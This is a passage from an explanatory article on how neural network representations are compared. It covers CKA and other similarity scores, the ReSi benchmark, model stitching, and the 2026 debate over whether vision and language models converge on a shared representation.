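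They tested this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier, using 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10. A single image had to move a long way before CKA became low. Moving a whole class reduced CKA to almost 0 much sooner, even though the direction they chose left the classes as easy to separate as before. The same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on the layer before and after the move.

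Davari and colleagues also took a classifier with an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it to keep its outputs while the CKA between its layers moved towards a target. Accuracy was 85.5% when the target was for all layers to look alike, and 85.4% when it was for all layers to look different. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree (85.5%) and a goblin (85.3%). In one of the altered networks, a group of images from a single class had moved away from all the others, which is the kind of change their theorem describes.

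These networks had changed inside, so CKA was right about their geometry, but it would be a mistake to infer from the scores that their behaviour had changed too. Davari and colleagues accept that such shifts may not occur in many applications, and they are most concerned about models whose training is unknown. However, something similar has happened without manipulation. Researchers found that many late layers of very wide or deep networks had a high CKA with one another, and later work traced this to a few dominant images. Recalculating a score without the most extreme inputs is an easy check for this.

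### Testing the scores themselves

Similarity has no agreed true value, so researchers have tested scores against differences they can measure or create. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding and colleagues, compared three scores with differences in the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the layers. Davari and colleagues report its finding that deleting a layer's weaker principal components could reduce accuracy significantly with little effect on CKA. Procrustes distance did well overall.

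*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 scores and six tests on image, language and graph networks:

- Accuracy: among networks that differ only in their random seed, do those with similar accuracy have similar layers?
- Outputs: do those with similar individual predictions have similar layers?
- Random labels: does the score separate networks that learned from true labels from networks that had to memorise random ones?
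- Shortcuts: does it separate networks according to how far their training images contained artificial hints about the label?
- Augmentation: does it separate networks that trained on differently altered versions of the data?
- Layer order: within one network, are nearby layers more similar than distant ones?

The table shows some of the results for the image classifier ResNet-18. The numbers for accuracy, outputs and layer order are rank correlations, and the others measure how well the score separates the groups. A value of 1 is perfect in every column.

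| Score | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard (shared nearest neighbours) | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

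The ranking of similarity measures changes with the data, though CKA looks like the best choice here. For the language model BERT on film reviews, CKA scored only 0.38 on the shortcut test and −0.06 on the accuracy test. Over all tests, it ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. The Jaccard score, which few studies use, did best for image models.

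Small choices in preparing the data can also change the results. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both matrices to the same size. In the BERT example, the scaled version scored 0.49 on random labels and the unscaled version 0.86.

The weakest results are in the two tests closest to behaviour. For ResNet-18, none of the 24 scores had a correlation above 0.36 with differences in accuracy or above 0.45 with differences in outputs. Networks that differ only in their seed are probably about equally accurate, so some of this weakness may be noise. Still, the benchmark supports using these scores to detect a large difference in training much more strongly than using them to predict how differently two networks will behave.

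### Same outputs, different layers

Shi and colleagues show how training can give networks different layers but the same outputs, as in Networks A and B. Their example is a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible mixing of the compressed values, so the task does not determine their geometry. Under plain gradient descent, the geometry depends on the random starting weights. CKA did not come within 0.01 of 1 in any of 48 pairs of training runs, however much data the runs used. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples.

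A low score between two networks can reflect their starting weights or training method even when they have learned the same task equally well. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of image models that had a low CKA even though both models were accurate on the large ImageNet dataset. They found no such pairs on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, where models with similar layers tended to have similar accuracy. They suggest that varied images allow several successful strategies, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular features.

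More similar layers don't guarantee better performance either. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analyse pairs of linear networks that learn the same rule from separate noisy samples. Suppose that signal and noise are equally strong and that α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input variables. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the two networks' representations is

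α(1 − α)/(2 − α) if α is below 1, and 1 − 1/α if it is above 1

The correlation is 0.05 for α = 0.1, 0.17 for α = 0.5, 0 for α = 1 and 0.5 for α = 2. From α = 0.1 to α = 0.5, the networks become more alike while their error on new data rises. Umar and Laio also found that similarity dips in nonlinear networks near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data.

### Same layers, different behaviour

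Two networks with identical hidden layers can also compute different functions. Changing Network A's outgoing weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1 leaves its hidden layer unchanged, so the CKA between the old and new layers is 1, but the network now computes OR instead of XOR.

Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers had relatively high CKA scores, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. This is possibly because early layers are still close to the image, so images with similar pixels stay close together whatever the filters are.

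Two networks can have the same activations and outputs on every input and still respond differently when a neuron's activation is changed. Suppose that Network A has an exact copy of h2. In one version, h2 and its copy both have an outgoing weight of −1. In another, h2 has −2 and the copy has 0. All the neurons and the output match across the two versions on every possible input, so every score based on activations is perfect. But setting the copy's activation to 0 on the input 11 changes the output from 0 to 1 in the first version and has no effect in the second.

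The two versions would also learn differently. Gradient descent adjusts a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight, so a new training example could change the copy in the first version but would not initially change the one in the second. Activations alone therefore can't show which parts of a layer a network uses, or how the layer will change with further training. Finding this out requires the weights, an intervention such as ablation, or more training.

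### Model stitching

Model stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's layer. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple connecting layer between them. If the combined network performs about as well as the originals, the late layers can use the early layers' output. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found early convolutional layers more interchangeable than later ones.

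Networks A and B pass this test perfectly despite their low CKA. To feed Network A's hidden layer into Network B's output neuron, the connecting layer can replace both g1 and g2 with h1/2 − h2. The output is then h1 − 2h2, which is XOR. In the other direction, the connecting layer can replace h1 with g1 + g2 and h2 with 0.

Whether stitching succeeds depends on which inputs the late layers must distinguish. If Network A's output neuron computed AND, no connecting layer could make it work with Network B's hidden layer, which has the same values for 00 and 11. Stitching Network A's hidden layer to Network B's output neuron would still succeed as long as that neuron computed XOR.

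The connecting layer also has to be simple. If it had two ReLU neurons, it could compute XOR from the raw inputs, and stitching would succeed even if the first network contributed nothing. Even with a linear connecting layer, the test shows only that the late layers can receive inputs they can use. Ciernik and colleagues therefore describe stitching as a measure of compatibility rather than similarity.

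### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data, whether that data is images, text or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

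According to Koepke and colleagues, the evidence on vision and language comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, the method finds the ten nearest images in a layer of a vision model, and the ten captions nearest to the image's own caption in a layer of a language model. The score is the average share of those ten captions that belong to the ten nearest images. More capable language models scored higher with the vision model DINOv2.

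Koepke and colleagues obtained a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so on average 1.35 of the ten neighbours match. This is clearly more than the 0.01 that random neighbours would give, but most neighbours are different. In several 2026 papers, researchers have since argued about what such scores show.

### Neighbours or distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied its calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, which inflates CKA. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(m − 1) for k neighbours and m inputs, regardless of width. The paper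 concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but it finds little evidence that they converge on distances or overall geometry.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore add a global score that ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree (the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length) and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with model size. When they gave less weight to shared links and neighbours whose distances differed between models, both scores fell, to 35% and 39% of their original values at one setting and to about 6% at a stricter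 one. Both also rose less with model size. In their view, models converge on relations between inputs at every scale, and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues weaken the global half of this argument. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the global score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend across model sizes.

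They also question whether calibration removes the trend in CKA. When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers that match best. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four model families they tested. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

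But their results also show how fragile these trends are. Their LLaMA-1 data covered only three model sizes. For the BLOOMZ models at middle depth, the correlation with size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. When they scaled each row to length 1 without first limiting extreme values, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Because a routine processing step can reverse the trend, its presence or absence is only weak evidence for or against convergence.

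### What happens with more images

Koepke and colleagues also object that two models can agree for lack of alternatives. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

Searching among 15 million images instead of 1,024 reduced the overlap from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models was stable only if the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured agreement on broad categories.

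Shi and colleagues reply that this decline is at least partly a change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection. In their tests, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell elevenfold, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell 64-fold, so some agreement remains at the finer scale. But the overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed. The change of scale therefore reveals a real difference between vision and language models, which is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' main point.

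Missing detail in the captions could explain some of the difference. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. Vision and language models then reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. The two scores differ because a few strong directions dominate CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of each model, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

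They also tested whether the trend with ability continues in newer language models. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, recent models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, though the trend partly continued for two of the original measures of ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the captions are part of the reason. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' clarity and relevance seem to matter more than their length. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant correlation with overlap.

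With the detailed captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3. That is higher than for CLIP, which learned from matched images and captions, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. These tests also used 1,024 images, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. Capable vision and language models agree on broad groupings of the same content, and when captions are informative, more knowledgeable language models agree more closely with vision models. To converge on a single representation, models would also have to agree on the nearest neighbours in a collection of millions, and so far only models of the same kind come close to that.
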